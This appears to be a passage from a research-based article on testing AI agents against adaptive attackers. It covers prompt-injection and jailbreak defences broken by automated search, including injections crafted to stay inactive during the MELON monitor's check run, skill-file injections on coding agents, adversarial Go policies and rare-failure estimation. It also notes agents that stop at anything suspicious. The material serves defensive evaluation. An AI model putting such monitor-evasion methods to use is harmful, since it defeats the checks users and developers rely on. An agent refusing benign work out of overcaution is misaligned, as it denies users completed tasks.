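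Each attacker should also be tested against the agent as it was before training. If an attacker cannot break the original agent either, its failure against the trained one is no evidence that the training helped.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and broke all of them. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

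One of the automated attackers used by Nasr and colleagues is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, like the generators described earlier. Another is a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to repeatedly change the most successful texts. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure none came from exploiting the scoring.

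| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
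| Check that the attacker cannot see | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

All the figures except Data Sentinel's are attack success rates over each benchmark's test cases. The benchmarks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Meta-SecAlign was trained on a prepared set of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

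Attacks on the MELON defence improved when the search was given a description of how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Without the description, the search found some injections that happened to work only in the real run. With it, the search soon produced injections that stayed inactive during the second run.

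Nasr and colleagues compare training on a fixed set of attacks with early work on image classifiers. Classifiers trained on attacks prepared in advance failed against new ones. Lasting gains came only when researchers optimised the attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they had used. This suggests that self-play is more likely to produce lasting gains than a fixed set of attacks. PIPETTE's agents are a partial counterexample, because they trained on one set and still resisted most attacks from two searches. He and colleagues have not yet reported retraining a generator against those agents.

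More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences. On a subset of the cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, 100%. The human figure combines hundreds of attempts by different people, so a single attacker would do worse. People may not remain the strongest attackers, since GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than human red-teamers did in OpenAI's 2026 comparison, but they can still find strategies that a generator's training never rewarded.

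Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose. Developers who want to measure partial progress need to report how much effort the attacker used as well as how often it succeeded.

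### The Go program that kept losing

Go makes the retraining test easier to interpret because the rules determine who won, so the generator can't succeed by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

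Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent is the generator, and its moves are the scenario. When KataGo played without search, the first opponent tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and KataGo won all 1,000 games against that opponent.

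They then trained a second opponent against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The opponent lost to human amateurs, so it was not simply a better player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

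KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The opponent won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against repaired versions. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 version, this time with KataGo using 4,096 visits, by forming a slightly different ring.

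In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough repairs: KataGo's continued training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and repair, and a different type of neural network. They trained new opponents against each repaired program.

| Repaired program | New opponent's attack | Program's visits per move | Games the opponent won |
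|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, from the ninth round's opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, from a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, from a separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
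| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents from earlier rounds, but the separately trained opponent beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That opponent was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. A developer who tested the program only against the earlier opponents would have concluded that the repair had worked.

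The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, exposed a new kind of weakness. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early, less specialised version of the ring opponent. Retraining a generator only from its final version may therefore miss weaknesses that retraining from an earlier version would find.

The repairs did make the program harder to attack. After about 1,400 days of computing on one graphics processor, the separately trained opponent still won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the institute behind the later experiments, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 program fell to 27% when the program used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training against a large enough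 collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attacks on the nine-round program and on the new type of network were still ring attacks, and doubted that the particular variant mattered much. If so, the new opponents mostly found the same weakness repeatedly. That would make the repairs look less effective, because KataGo had trained on many examples of the ring and still did not learn the general lesson that amateurs pick up easily.

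The comparison with language-model agents is imperfect. A Go program has to answer its opponent's moves, while an email agent can safely ignore a stranger's instructions. But the email agent faces far more kinds of input.

### When a weak attacker finds nothing

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran 793 episodes in which agents used simulated websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. Saban wrote the attacks by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers. Four of the six papers Saban audited tested a model that is no longer available and did not release their optimised attack texts.

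Of the 793 episodes, 564 were single-step tests on older models. On longer tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks succeeded, excluding a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, two of 158 attacks succeeded.

If each attack succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 140 attempts would be (1 − p)^140. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is 2.6%, the upper end of the 95% interval that Saban reports. The bound applies only to similar attacks on similar sites, not to a better attacker. The same two models did much worse on a companion benchmark for coding agents, where the attacks sat in skill files, documents that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. One method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and one succeeded in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Averaged over all the methods,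 the success rates were 33.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4.

Saban also ran an automated attacker on the browser tasks, using the random search that *Learning to Inject* compared with its trained generator. The search had five attempts at each of ten cases per model and broke none. By the same calculation, zero in ten cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The trained generator in *Learning to Inject* had up to 260 attempts per case, and Saban says the random-search result sets no limit on what such a generator could do. Anthropic's browser tests, which allowed repeated attempts, broke 1.29% of scenarios on Sonnet 4.6, according to the system card that Saban cites.

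The single-step tests on older models served as a control. The same test setup recorded attack success rates of 6.16% and 6.88% per episode there, so it could detect a successful attack. A developer can therefore conclude from the zeros that simple, readable injections no longer work well on these models in a browser.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

The formula for a tester's chance of seeing a rare failure also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but it reaches 63% over 1,000. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be a serious obstacle if each failed attempt risks exposure, but a small one if the attacker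 can send emails for almost nothing.

Attempts on the same case are rarely independent. In *Climbing the Hill*, the generator succeeded in 18.3% of attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra and broke 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. If every attempt had been independent, with an 18.3% chance of success, the generator would have broken about 87% of cases. Some cases must have been much harder than others, so the successes were concentrated in the easy ones. A developer needs to report both figures, because neither can be calculated from the other.

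The number of attempts can also change which defence looks best. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested agents that must keep to a company's policy. When simulated users made no strategic effort to break the rules, the better defences kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. With CRAFT, an attacker that knows the policy and plans its approach, attack success rates climbed steeply and converged across all the defences. By the fourth attempt, even the strongest defence had failed more than 80% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 33% per attempt would be enough to produce that result.

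### From test failures to a real-world rate

Importance sampling, which weights each failure by how common its scenario is in nature compared with the test, can turn test failures into an estimate of the real-world rate. Suppose a generator draws one type of scenario 50% of the time, and that type makes up 0.05% of the natural distribution. Its weight is

0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001

If the agent fails in 40 of 100 draws, and every failure is of that type, the estimated real-world failure rate is 40 × 0.001 / 100 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, which is a thousandth of the raw 40%.

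The estimate is good for that type of scenario and poor for everything else. The other 50 or so draws represent 99.95% of real use, so each has a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would have added 2 / 100, or two percentage points, to the total and raised it fiftyfold. Even with no failures in those 50 draws, the true failure rate in the scenarios they represent could be several percent.

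Uesato and colleagues state that an estimate of the failure rate is unbiased only if the test has some chance of drawing every scenario in which the agent can fail. A generator that has collapsed onto a few strategies doesn't meet this condition. If the test can draw every such scenario but draws some dangerous ones too rarely, it will usually underestimate the failure rate, because most samples will miss them, and will occasionally overestimate it by a lot.

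To avoid this, the tester should not draw only the most dangerous scenarios. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each scenario in proportion to

natural frequency × √(probability of failure)

If the agent fails 1% of the time in one scenario and 0.01% in another, and both are equally common, the tester should sample the first scenario ten times as often, not 100 times. Nobody knows the true failure probabilities in advance, so the method uses a trained network's predictions. In a simulated driving task, the weighted method needed 750 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside and using their result if they turn up several failures. This protects against a network that predicts badly and at most doubles the number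 of episodes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used trained background drivers to test self-driving cars. These drivers cause dangerous situations more often than real drivers do, so each test run is weighted to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. If a real driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.01 and the trained driver does so with probability 0.5, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.02. Two such manoeuvres in one run would multiply it by 0.0004.

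Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that the researchers trained the drivers' networks only on safety-critical data, which addresses the curse of rarity that Feng and Liu had described earlier. The team estimates that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. The natural probabilities come from recorded driving, and any error in them carries over to the estimate, as it did with the pilots in adaptive stress testing.

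Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures of language models without a generator. For each query in a test set, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. This probability can be so low that a tester would be unlikely to see the behaviour in any reply they read. They found that the largest probability in the set grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer could measure the growth up to 10,000 queries and extend the trend to 10 million. Their forecasts worked over increases of up to a thousandfold, for behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or taking power-seeking actions.

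The method assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. It suits ordinary users, whose most dangerous query arises by chance, but it would understate the risk from an attacker who searches for one. A developer who expects deliberate attacks should report the forecast alongside results from a retrained generator.

### Clean-task checks

An agent that stops at anything suspicious will also have a low attack success rate, so He and colleagues require two other measurements alongside it: how often the agent completes its tasks when nothing adversarial is present, and how often it completes the user's task during an attack. The developer should take both before and after the safety training, on the same tasks. The tasks without attacks should include harmless material that resembles an attack, such as a colleague's genuine request inside an email. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors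 already raise more false alarms than the other defences, so making a detector stricter could harm performance on these tasks more than it helps against attackers.

The agent must also be able to complete the task normally. In Saban's study, GPT-4o completed none of the longer browser tasks even without an attack. One attack that told it to stop counted as a success, although the task would have failed anyway. In one set of 40 attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only 28 used tasks that the model could complete normally. None of those 28 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

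In Go, Wang and colleagues ran this check directly by playing the patched KataGo against the original. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with search, so the patch weakened the program slightly at most.

Small losses on clean tasks are hard to detect. If an agent's completion rate falls from 60% to 57% after training, a developer who tests each version on a separate random sample would need about 4,200 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. On AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, a three-point drop is about three tasks.
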